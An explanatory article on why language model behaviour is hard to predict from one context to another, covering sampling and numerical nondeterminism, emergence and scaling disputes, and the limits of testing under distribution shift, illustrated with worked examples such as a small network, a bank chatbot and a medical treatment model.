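# Why the behaviour of AI models cannot be fully predicted from one context to another

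## What does it mean to say that an AI model is unpredictable?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do AI agents, which can use tools such as a web browser or a code editor to carry out tasks. Developers train the models on very large amounts of data rather than writing rules for them to follow. As a result, a developer can know every number inside a model and still not know how it will behave in an untested situation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in real use.

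People use the word "unpredictable" for several different things. Some facts about a model's future behaviour are nearly impossible to predict, while others are fairly easy. Knowing how a model produces a reply helps to tell them apart.

### How a language model produces a reply

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Breeden (2026), in *The Simple Mathematics of Large Language Models*, gives the example of "unhappiness", which might become "un", "happi" and "ness", and puts a typical vocabulary at about 50,000 tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. After "The cat sat on the", it might give "mat" and "floor" high probabilities and "democracy" a low one. The program then picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A reply of 500 tokens takes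 500 of these rounds. The probability of a whole text w₁, w₂, …, wₙ is therefore a product:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each factor depends on all the tokens before it, so one different token early in a reply can change everything after it.

The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units, loosely based on neurons, that pass numbers to one another. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. During training, the model predicts the next token in existing text and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This process repeats across trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model further, for example by rewarding the kinds of replies that people prefer. The weights then stay fixed while people use the model.

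The intermediate numbers the network computes, called activations, are different for every input. In the sentence "I deposited money at the bank", a mechanism called attention mixes information from "deposited" and "money" into the activations for "bank". In "we walked along the river bank", the same weights produce different activations for "bank".

Mathematically, an AI model is a fixed function, and the user's prompt is part of its input. The input also includes the earlier turns of the conversation, any instructions that a company has placed before the user's first message, and any text returned by a tool. Together these make up the context, and changing any part of it changes the input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, possible sequences of just ten tokens, and real contexts often contain thousands. Developers can therefore test only a tiny fraction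 of possible contexts. As Breeden explains, the model has to generalise, so from "The cat sat on the mat" it should learn something that applies to "The dog lay on the rug". Generalisation makes the model useful on inputs nobody has tried, but nobody has checked what it does with those inputs.

The last step is the choice of token, which usually involves chance. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes it as a weighted random choice, controlled by a setting called temperature. If the network gives token i a score zᵢ, its probability at temperature T is

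pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Sampling means drawing each token at random according to its probability, which depends on the temperature setting. Suppose the top token scores one point more than the runner-up. At a temperature of 1, it is about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as the runner-up, and at 0.5 it is about 7.4 times as likely. At a temperature of 0, the program always takes the top token, which is called greedy decoding.

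### Complex systems

A complex system has many interacting parts, and its overall behaviour is hard to work out from the parts taken one by one. In road traffic, for example, each driver follows simple habits, such as braking when the car in front brakes. On a crowded motorway, one tap on the brakes can grow into a jam that stops cars some distance behind, while on an empty road the same tap has no effect on other cars. Inspecting every car would not explain the jam, which moves backwards along the road even though all the cars in it face forwards. This is an example of emergence, in which a whole has properties that its parts lack and that can be described at the level of the whole.

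Emergence often makes prediction easier. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of an engineer who can predict how a fluid flows from bulk properties such as its pressure and total mass, without tracking individual molecules. The paper classes language models with brains and economies as complex systems that learn from their surroundings, although researchers dispute which abilities of language models should be called "emergent". It also notes that there is no theory yet of what language models will be able to do as they grow. Researchers can examine a model's small-scale details, but they are still looking for bulk properties that would predict its behaviour as pressure helps predict the flow of a fluid.

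### Four different predictions

A bank that uses a language model to answer customers' questions might want to know at least four things in advance.

A bank that uses a chatbot might want to predict, word for word, the chatbot's reply to a particular customer. It might want to predict what share of next month's replies will misstate an interest rate, assuming next month's questions resemble last month's. It might want to know how the model will behave in a new kind of situation, such as after the bank connects it to the payment system and lets it move money. Or the bank might want to know what its supplier's next, larger model will be able to do.

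Developers can predict some things about future models better than others. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that a model's average error in predicting text falls very regularly as developers add data, computing power and weights. Developers can calculate that improvement before they pay for it. Particular skills improved much less regularly. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion weights got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, while a version with 13 billion got 8% and one with 175 billion got 80%. Some jumps of this kind look gradual under finer scoring, but a forecaster with only the small models' results would have had little reason to expect 80%. The paper compares this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than any single day.

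Most of what follows concerns how often a model does something across a known mix of prompts, and how it behaves in new kinds of situation. A decision to release a model depends heavily on both. Developers measure how often the model fails on a sample of prompts, then must judge whether the result will hold for users, tools and tasks that were not in the sample. A difference between the sampled inputs and those the model receives in use is called distribution shift.

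### Randomness is a separate matter

Sampling is the most visible reason why a chatbot answers the same question differently on different days, but it does not fully explain why models are unpredictable. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) tested two small and fairly old models. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer. At a temperature of 0, which removes random sampling, exact repeats of a prompt still gave distinct answers in about 24% of runs for one model and 9% for the other.

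The figure at temperature 0 is above zero even though greedy decoding involves no chance. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that the same prompt would always give the same reply on an ideal computer with unlimited precision. But real computers round their numbers, so the order of an addition can change its result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1.

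The clearest demonstration of the effect is in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025. Its researchers asked a large open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The replies differed because the load on the server varied. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which the chip adds numbers up. When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that the order no longer depended on the load, all 1,000 replies were the same. The rewritten calculations were slower. In a separate trial on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

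Rounding matters only at certain points in a reply. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran small models with greedy decoding in two 16-bit number formats on the same hardware. Between 49% and 100% of the replies differed, depending on the model and the test. In one set of maths problems, the top two tokens were nearly tied at the point where the replies diverged. The median gap between their scores was about 0.00001, and in 30 of 59 cases it was exactly zero. In matched replies that stayed the same, the median gap was about 5.9. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, found a similar pattern when they made tiny changes to the numbers that represent a prompt. Most changes had no effect on the model's final layer, but a few caused a sudden jump. Near a tie between two tokens, neighbouring points on a very fine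 grid of these changes produced different top tokens about 16% of the time.

Randomness has known causes, and engineers can remove at least some of them if they accept slower software. The unpredictability that remains matters more for safety. A model that always gives the same reply to the same context can still do something nobody expected in a context nobody has tried. Cryptographic hash functions, which websites use to store passwords, are an extreme case. They involve no chance, yet no one can guess the output for a new input without running the function. Language models are far more regular, but they too can be hard to predict even when no chance is involved.

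A developer can predict a repeatable model's exact reply to a known prompt by running a copy of the model. This method does not work for future prompts, because the developer does not have them yet. Agents are even harder to predict, because much of their context consists of web pages, error messages and other people's replies that do not exist until the agent has started work.

It is just as common for behaviour to be random but easy to predict on average. Nobody can say how the next toss of a biased coin will land, but if it comes up heads 70% of the time, 1,000 tosses will give close to 700 heads. Language models often behave like this. Du and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, a set of programming problems in both number formats. Only 26.2% of its answers matched token for token, but in 97.6% of cases the two programs either both passed the tests or both failed them. The model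 solved about half of the problems, so the agreement can't be explained by it passing or failing nearly all of them. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports three runs of GPT-5 on the same task. The test cases it wrote could differ between runs, but its success rate stayed close to 96%.

A model's average score can stay stable even when many of its individual answers change. When Du and colleagues gave the same Qwen model school maths problems, changing the number format turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, on 19% of them. If the changes in both directions roughly cancel out, the overall score hardly moves. That score is still useful to a developer comparing two models, but a student with one problem to solve may get a right answer in one format and a wrong one in the other.

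### Unpredictable to whom, about what, and where

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) offers a definition that makes room for all of these cases. It makes unpredictability relative to a set of predictors with a limited budget (of data, computing power or time), a quantity to predict, and a distribution of contexts. In its simpler form, for a system s that handles a request i from a user u, the definition reads:

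Unpredictability = min over p̂ in F of E[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ]

Here F is the set of available predictors and p̂ is one of them. V is the quantity of interest, such as whether a reply is correct or safe, and v is the value it turns out to have. S is a penalty for bad forecasts, and E is the average over the contexts in question. A system's unpredictability is the average penalty for the best available predictor. One common penalty is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For the biased coin, the best possible forecast is always 70%, which gives an average penalty of 0.21. A forecaster who says 50% every time gets 0.25. No method can average less than 0.21, because that much of the penalty comes from the randomness of the coin itself.

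For a system with no randomness, the lowest possible penalty for wrong predictions is zero if the predictor can be any computer program. In practice, finding that perfect predictor is intractable. Whether a deterministic model is unpredictable therefore depends on the forecasters as well as the model, and an unpredictable model can become predictable when somebody finds a better method.

The paper illustrates the role of contexts with six imaginary self-driving cars that all succeed on 62.5% of trips but differ in how well a passenger can predict which trips will fail. One car's failures depend almost entirely on how winding the road is, so a passenger can look at the map and decide whether to get in. For two others, the passenger needs to know about both the bends and the fog. For the last two, failures follow no simple pattern with either bends or fog, so the passenger can rely only on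 the average success rate.

A system can be predictable in this sense and still work badly, as a car that crashed on every trip would be. It can also be predictable without anyone knowing its exact output in advance. A company that asks a model for a marketing speech wants original wording, and may need only a reliable forecast that the speech will contain nothing offensive. The paper proposes finding the conditions in which a system works well and forecasts about it are accurate, and using the system only in those conditions. In the bank's case, a forecaster who does well on last month's questions has shown that the chatbot is predictable on similar questions. The payment system brings a different distribution of contexts, for which the penalty is still unknown.

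## Why does knowing every weight not tell us what a model will do?

A developer cannot work out from a chatbot's weights how it will behave once it can move money, even though the developer has every weight, knows the exact rules of the arithmetic, and can stop the program at any point to read the activations. Biologists have no comparable access to a brain. The AI company Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it understood the mathematics of a trained network exactly, but not why the mathematics led to the behaviour it saw. The philosopher Havlík quotes this remark in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) and calls the situation "creation without understanding".

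CSET, a technology policy research centre at Georgetown University, compares neural networks with cars. Engineers design the parts of a car for a purpose, so people who know the design can explain how the parts make the car move. Nobody designs a language model's weights one by one. They start as random numbers, and training adjusts them all together without producing a list of what each weight is for.

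### A network small enough to work out by hand

The difficulty already appears in a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two units, h₁ and h₂. Each unit adds up its inputs, and h₂ also subtracts 1. If the total is negative, the unit gives zero instead:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

If each input is either 0 or 1, there are four cases:

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | output |
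|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the output when x₂ is 0 and subtracts 1 when x₂ is 1, so predicting the effect of changing x₁ requires knowing x₂.

The same is true of the weights. The −2 in the last formula has no effect in the first three rows, because h₂ is zero there. Changing it to −10 would leave the first three outputs the same and lower the fourth from 0 to −8. An engineer who tested only the first three inputs would find no difference between the two networks.

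The "max" steps cause this. Without them, the formulas simplify to output = 2 − x₁ − x₂, and raising x₁ by 1 lowers the output by 1 whatever x₂ is. A network without such steps would be easy to understand but not very useful because, as Havlík explains, any number of purely linear layers merge into a single layer, which cannot represent complicated patterns.

With two units, we can still list everything the network can do. The output is 0 when both units are at zero, x₁ + x₂ when only h₁ is above zero, and 2 − x₁ − x₂ when both are. But each extra unit can double the number of combinations of units at zero and above zero. A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Large language models have millions of units, and their attention mechanism adds further interactions. Many combinations never occur, but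 there are still too many left for anyone to check each one.

We can find out what a network will do with one particular input by running it. Questions about all inputs are harder to answer, such as whether any customer's message could lead the chatbot to transfer money to the wrong account, because there are too many possible messages to check. This is a more ordinary obstacle than the one computer scientists have proved, which is that no general method can answer certain questions about programs.

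### What changes with billions of weights

In the small network, an engineer can at least say what each unit does. For inputs of 0 and 1, h₂ is above zero only when both inputs are 1. Units in large networks rarely have such a clear role. Havlík gives the example of a network that recognises cats, even in pictures it has never processed before. This ability depends on weights throughout the network, not on any single neuron or layer, and in general nobody can rewrite it as a list of logical rules.

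*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies when small language models in the Pythia family learn to continue a repeated sequence. A model typically went from failing to succeeding within a short stretch of training. The researchers examined attention heads, the components that set how much each earlier token contributes to the activations for the current one. They copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after this change into the version of the model from just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, but no single head accounted for it. The model needed one head to link each token to the one before it and another to find the token to copy.

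Large networks also tend to contain several parts that do much the same thing. Suppose two units, a and b, always have the same value, and the output is the larger of the two. Removing either one changes nothing, so an engineer who removed parts one at a time would conclude that neither mattered, although removing both would destroy the ability they support. Testing every pair would catch this example, but a network with a million units has about 500 billion pairs, and some abilities may have more than one backup.

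Prediction is harder still in a model with many layers, because a change in an early layer alters the inputs of every later layer, where its effect may grow, shrink or cancel out. The effect also depends on the rest of the prompt, as the effect of x₁ depended on x₂. After the model adds each token to the text, it repeats the calculation with the longer input.

Training can also be extremely sensitive to small differences. Havlík cites a 2021 experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing one starting weight by about 0.0000000001 could affect the trained network as much as choosing a whole new set of starting weights. A developer therefore cannot expect two training runs to produce the same network, even with the same data and design. A finished model is not necessarily as sensitive to its inputs, since Islam and colleagues found that most tiny changes to a prompt's numbers have no effect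 on the final layer.

A language model's output follows completely from its parts, just as the small network's does. CSET notes that some philosophers use "emergence" for wholes that nobody could predict from their parts even in principle, and says that this meaning does not apply to neural networks. Predicting a neural network's output from its parts is possible but extremely laborious, and for a single input the work amounts to running the model.

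### Behaviours that nobody designed

If researchers cannot easily work out a model's behaviour from its weights, they can start by studying the behaviour itself. Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023) argue in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* that the field should do this. They call a behaviour emergent if it is a property of the whole system and is hard to predict from how the lower-level parts work. In their view, researchers discover such behaviours in language models more often than they engineer them.

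Their main example is copying. A program that summarises news articles has to reproduce names that were not in its training data. In 2017, researchers built a mechanism into a neural network to copy words from the article. The Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, has no such mechanism. Its designers dropped a component of older networks so that the calculations would run faster on parallel chips. The ability to copy appeared as a side effect when people trained Transformers on text. Researchers first noticed the copying in the outputs and later found attention heads that do it.

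In 2019, OpenAI's researchers reported that adding "TL;DR" (internet slang for "too long; didn't read") after an article made GPT-2, an early language model, write a summary. Nobody had programmed that command, but the training data contained many texts in which a summary followed those letters. Holtzman and colleagues doubt that benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) could have revealed this, since a benchmark measures only what its designers thought to ask. Models can also lack abilities they were designed to have. Engineers have built several networks to make use of very long texts, but later studies found that these networks often did not use the distant parts.

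The paper gives "behaviour" an exact meaning. A model M takes an input X and some randomness R, and produces an output. A behaviour B is a simpler function that takes only the input and predicts some feature of the output, such as whether the reply will get stuck repeating itself. The score of a behaviour is its mutual information with the model's output:

I(M(X, R); B(X)) = H(M(X, R)) − H(M(X, R) | B(X))

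H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the output before applying the rule, and the second is the uncertainty that remains after. Suppose half of a bank's customers write in English and half in French, and the rule is that the chatbot replies in the customer's language. If the rule always holds, it provides one bit of information about the reply. If it fails one time in ten for both languages, and nothing else in the reply shows which language the customer used, it provides about 0.53 bits.

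A high score is not enough, because a copy of a model with no randomness would get the best possible score and explain nothing. Holtzman and colleagues therefore add a penalty for length, so a good behaviour is short to state and still removes a lot of uncertainty. The bank's rule fits in one sentence, while a copy of the chatbot may have hundreds of billions of weights.

The score also depends on the mix of inputs. The language rule might hold for nearly all customers' questions but fail when the chatbot reads a German error message from the payment system. The paper considers an extreme mix in which every possible string of text is equally likely. Almost all such strings are gibberish, so rules stated in ordinary words would be of little use, because they usually refer to what a text means. A short rule about behaviour therefore normally applies only in some contexts, and finding out which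 ones is a separate task.

Researchers have advantages that people who study brains or economies lack. They can save a model's complete state, repeat an experiment exactly, and change one weight and then restore it. Measuring an activation does not disturb it. For these reasons, Holtzman and colleagues call generative models the easiest complex systems to study. But most of these advantages disappear when a company offers access only through the internet and can alter the model without notice. Experimenters also choose the inputs, and may leave clues in them that real users would not. Even with full access, the task is very large. Holtzman and colleagues estimated in 2023 that if all progress stopped, researchers would need decades to catalogue the general behaviours of the models already released.

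### Systems that respond to attempts at control

Traffic, ecosystems and markets are also hard to manage because they react to interventions, and this feedback can make a sensible measure work less well than expected. A city that builds a road to relieve congestion may attract enough new drivers to fill it. Doctors who prescribe too little of an antibiotic may help resistant bacteria spread.

Some AI safety researchers argue that neural networks belong in the same group. During training, each weight changes in response to the effects of all the others, so a correction in one place leads to adjustments elsewhere. If a developer blocks one kind of request after release, some users reword it, and the developer then faces prompts that did not exist during testing. Engineers usually make systems safer by dividing them into separate modules and adding spare parts. Training does not produce clean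 modules, though, and the spare copies it does produce make the network harder to analyse.

Critics have objected that the argument is circular. If "complex system" partly means a system whose behaviour is hard to work out, then the claim that complex systems are hard to predict and control follows partly from the definition. This is a fair criticism of the label, because calling a language model a complex system does not explain why it surprises people. The explanation has to come from details such as interacting units, duplicated parts and users who change their prompts. Critics also point out that the standard examples describe a single attempt at control, whereas cities and central banks try repeatedly and learn from the results, as AI developers do when they retrain a model after a failure.

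Another objection is that drivers and bacteria adapt to their surroundings, whereas a neuron in a trained network only does arithmetic with fixed weights. Defenders of the comparison reply that groups of neurons might come to act like agents even though single neurons do not, much as a compulsion can persist in a human brain against the person's wishes, but this is speculative. Their stronger reply is that users, competitors and attackers respond to what the model does and so change the contexts it encounters, which can create a feedback loop even if the weights stay fixed.

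### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

The best-known dispute about emergence in AI is over the narrower question of whether abilities appear suddenly as developers make models larger. This use of the word goes back to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay in which the physicist Philip Anderson argued that as systems become more complex, new properties can appear that nobody could predict even from exact knowledge of the small-scale details. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues drew on Anderson's idea through the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who had described emergence as a change in quantity that leads to a change in kind. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it.

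One of their examples was GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition, described earlier. Another was the Word in Context benchmark, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing when it had one example to follow. Its developers suspected that the model's design was at fault and suggested a different kind of network. Google then trained PaLM, a model of the same general design with 540 billion weights, and it scored above chance. These models are now old, but the episode shows that experts misjudged what a larger model would do.

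The main challenge came from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They argued that the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has five tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. If only a perfect answer counts, then

accuracy ≈ p⁵

A model that gets each token right with probability 0.6 gets all five tokens of an addition answer right about 8% of the time. At 0.9 this rises to 59%, and at 0.99 to 95%. The average number of correct tokens rises much more gradually, from 3 to 4.5 to 4.95. Steady improvement on single tokens can therefore look like a sudden ability to add when only fully correct answers are counted.

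The researchers tested this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted how many tokens in each answer needed correcting, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also gave the models more test questions and found that the smaller models' accuracy was low but not zero. With only 100 questions, an accuracy of 0.1% will usually look like zero. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of benchmarks, over 92% of the claimed cases of emergence came from two scoring methods, both of which give no credit for a nearly correct answer.

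Wei and colleagues had already warned that all-or-nothing scoring could disguise gradual progress, but they also pointed out that jumps occurred on multiple-choice tasks. CSET adds that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter, because a program that almost works may be useless. It also observes that researchers devised the smoother scores after seeing the jumps. Forecasters would need to choose the right measure in advance, which is hard for an ability such as helping someone plan a biological attack.

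Even if every ability improved smoothly with model size, the effect of one part of a network would still depend on the others, as it does in the network with two units. Schaeffer's argument about scoring concerns how results change from one model size to the next. It does not establish his broader claim, made to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, that there was no evidence that the whole was greater than the sum of its parts.

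### What later experiments found

Several later studies found jumps that remain even with better scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training and used the probability of the correct answer as a gradual score. Performance on two exam-style benchmarks still began to improve only after a model's average error in predicting text fell below a certain level. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a Transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers.

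*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that fits neither side of the dispute neatly. Researchers normally train one model of each size, but this team trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that could handle the longer numbers and those that mostly could not. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. Someone who had trained only one model of each size might have seen a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on luck.

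The two groups remained when the researchers replaced all-or-nothing accuracy with a continuous measure of error. They found a similar split in a language model with 500 million weights, after resetting some of its final layers and retraining it 80 times on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up a tenth of the data, some versions scored near 0% because they never learned to answer in the required format, while others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. A model three times as large scored about 25% or higher in every run. Full training runs of the largest models are too expensive to repeat this way, so nobody knows how much luck affects their abilities.

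Baherwani and colleagues found the same kind of chance in when models learn an ability. They compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared at different points in different runs, and some of the smaller models never learned it. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and every model in the two largest sizes learned it. A forecaster could therefore have predicted that a larger model would probably learn the task, but not when a particular run would learn it.

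There has also been progress on forecasting. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion weights and fitted a simple formula to their benchmark scores:

−log Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, adjusted for guessing where necessary, C is the amount of computation used in training, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. The formula predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation, with an average error of about 2 percentage points over 12 benchmarks. The largest error was 5.6 points, on school maths problems. The researchers fitted the formula only to models that already scored at least 5 points above chance, so it can predict how an existing ability will grow but is little help in predicting abilities that smaller models lack.

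In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, however, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the others, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped, varied erratically or showed no trend. Details of the test also mattered. Scores on a benchmark of common-sense questions followed a clean trend in one research group's experiments and an irregular one in another's. Both groups had trained models on some of the same data, but their models and question formats differed.

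One reason for the irregularity is that most tests compare the right answer with particular wrong ones. This makes scores harder to forecast, as Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues explain in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct option from 30% to 40%. It will choose that option if the three wrong ones have 20% each, but not if one of them has risen to 45%. A forecaster therefore also has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change.

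Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, conclude that careful scoring reduces the irregularities but doesn't eliminate them. They rely on a more stable pattern: models trained on the same data that predict text equally well tend to have the same abilities, even if nobody could have named those abilities beforehand. This would let a developer compare two designs using little compute, but it is a weaker guide to behaviour in new contexts. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports a case in which two models predicted text equally well but behaved very differently under distribution shift.

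### Descriptions that leave out the parts

A sudden jump in a score does not show what has changed inside a model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore distinguishes between jumps caused by a pass mark and what it calls mechanistic emergence, in which a larger model solves a task by a different kind of internal process. To show mechanistic emergence, researchers would have to intervene in the network, for example by switching off the supposed mechanism and checking whether the ability disappears.

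Krakauer and colleagues go further and argue that suddenness has little to do with emergence. A computer program may do nothing useful until a programmer adds the last missing line, and then work perfectly, without having reorganised itself in any interesting way. They say a system shows emergence only if a shorter description of it still predicts what it will do, so that people can ignore most of the details. Engineers, for example, can build a bridge using the properties of steel and concrete, without quantum mechanics. On this reading of Anderson, the "different" in "More Is Different" refers to the new quantities, such as pressure, that describe a system once it has enough parts.

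This almost reverses how AI researchers have used the word. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if nobody could have predicted it from smaller models, whereas for Krakauer and colleagues emergence is what makes prediction from a few quantities possible. The two uses are compatible, since a person may be unable to predict a fluid's behaviour from its molecules but still predict it well from its pressure. But they suggest different research. Looking for jumps in ability gives warning that a larger model may have new abilities, while a search for compressed descriptions might let a developer predict how an existing model will behave.

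That search is harder for language models than for fluids. Water molecules are all alike, and simple rules produce the waves. In a language model, training adjusts each weight separately to fit a vast and varied body of text. Krakauer and colleagues call this "knowledge-in" emergence, because much of the complexity comes from the data. Researchers cannot show from outward behaviour alone that such a system has a simpler, higher-level description, so they also have to find the internal quantities that the description would rely on.

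Krakauer and colleagues discuss a small model trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found what looked like a representation of the board in its activations, although nobody had given the model a board. If the model relies on that representation, a person could predict its moves from the position of the pieces and ignore thousands of activations. But a later study described the internal process as a large collection of rules of thumb, which would take longer to describe than a board. Krakauer and colleagues also think the evidence is weak that the representation drives the model's predictions.

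People can often predict what a friend will do from a short description of what the friend wants and believes, without knowing anything about the friend's neurons. The behaviours that Holtzman and colleagues hope to catalogue would let people predict language models in a similar way. Any such description works only within limits. The usual equations for fluids apply to water in a pipe but fail for a gas so thin that its molecules rarely collide, and physicists can calculate roughly where the equations stop working. There is no comparable way to calculate where the rule that a chatbot replies in its customer's language stops working.

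## What can behaviour in one setting prove about behaviour in another?

Suppose the bank's chatbot has answered 1,000 test questions without misstating an interest rate. If customers' questions come from the same mix as the test, this is strong evidence that it will rarely misstate a rate to them. A chatbot that did so in more than 0.3% of its replies would have had less than a 5% chance of answering all 1,000 questions without a misstatement. But the calculation applies only to that mix of questions. *Context disaster*, an Arbital article on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), compares testing to drawing samples from a barrel. Random draws from one barrel support conclusions about later draws from the same barrel, but they support conclusions about another barrel only if there is some reason to think the two are similar.

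Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how misleading a test can be when a condition is rare in testing and common in use. One of his examples is a self-driving car whose owner lives in a snowy region. Suppose snow falls on 1 in 10,000 test drives but on half of the owner's drives. After 1,000 test drives, there is about a 90% chance that the car has never met snow. A car that always fails in snow would then have the same test record as a car that never does. If m is the number of tests, ε the share of tests with snow, δ the share of real drives with snow, and L the amount by which snow raises the failure rate, then

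average error ≥ (δL / 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

With these numbers the right-hand side is about 0.11, so whatever method the testers use, there is some car whose failure rate they will misjudge by at least 11 percentage points on average. They would need about 30,000 drives for a 95% chance of meeting snow even once. Testers who suspect that snow matters can deliberately test in it, so the result is most worrying for conditions that nobody has thought of.

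Philosophers call it "underdetermination" when the same evidence fits several explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of René Descartes, who noted that his experiences would be the same if an evil demon were causing them. A more ordinary version arises when language models are trained. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) considers two tokens that always occur together, in the same order, in the training data. Nothing in the data shows whether the first token, the second or both affect what comes next. A model could rely on either token or both, and the difference would show only when someone used one without the other.

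### A medical example

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works through an example small enough to check by hand. An imaginary medical AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. The patient's outcome, either good (1) or bad (0), depends on the treatment, the patient's blood pressure (also 0 or 1), and hidden factors such as fitness. The hidden factors divide patients into five equally common types, but nobody can observe a patient's type.

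| Patient type | Blood pressure | Outcome with treatment 0 | Outcome with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Treatment 1 works better on average, so an AI that wants good outcomes will choose it. The researchers assume that the AI has a world model, an internal representation of what causes what in its surroundings. They also assume that this model correctly predicts how often each combination of blood pressure and outcome occurs under each treatment.

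A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1. Patients of types 1 and 4 had that blood pressure anyway, so their outcomes stay the same. Patients of types 2, 3 and 5 never had it, and the old data contain nothing about how they would respond. Here are two world models that fill the gap differently:

| Patient type | Model A, treatment 0 | Model A, treatment 1 | Model B, treatment 0 | Model B, treatment 1 |
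|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An AI with model A would choose treatment 1 for the new patients, and an AI with model B would choose treatment 0. Before the second drug arrived, the two AIs would have made the same choices and predictions for every patient, so watching a million more of the original patients would not help the hospital tell the AIs apart.

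### When an observer can rule out a decision

The old data still limit what the AI can expect. With the second drug, 40% of patients are of types 1 and 4, whose outcomes are known. Treatment 1 works for all of them, so its average benefit is between 0.4, if it fails for everyone else, and 1, if it works for everyone else. Treatment 0 works for half of them, so its average benefit is between 0.2 and 0.8. These ranges overlap, so either treatment could be better.

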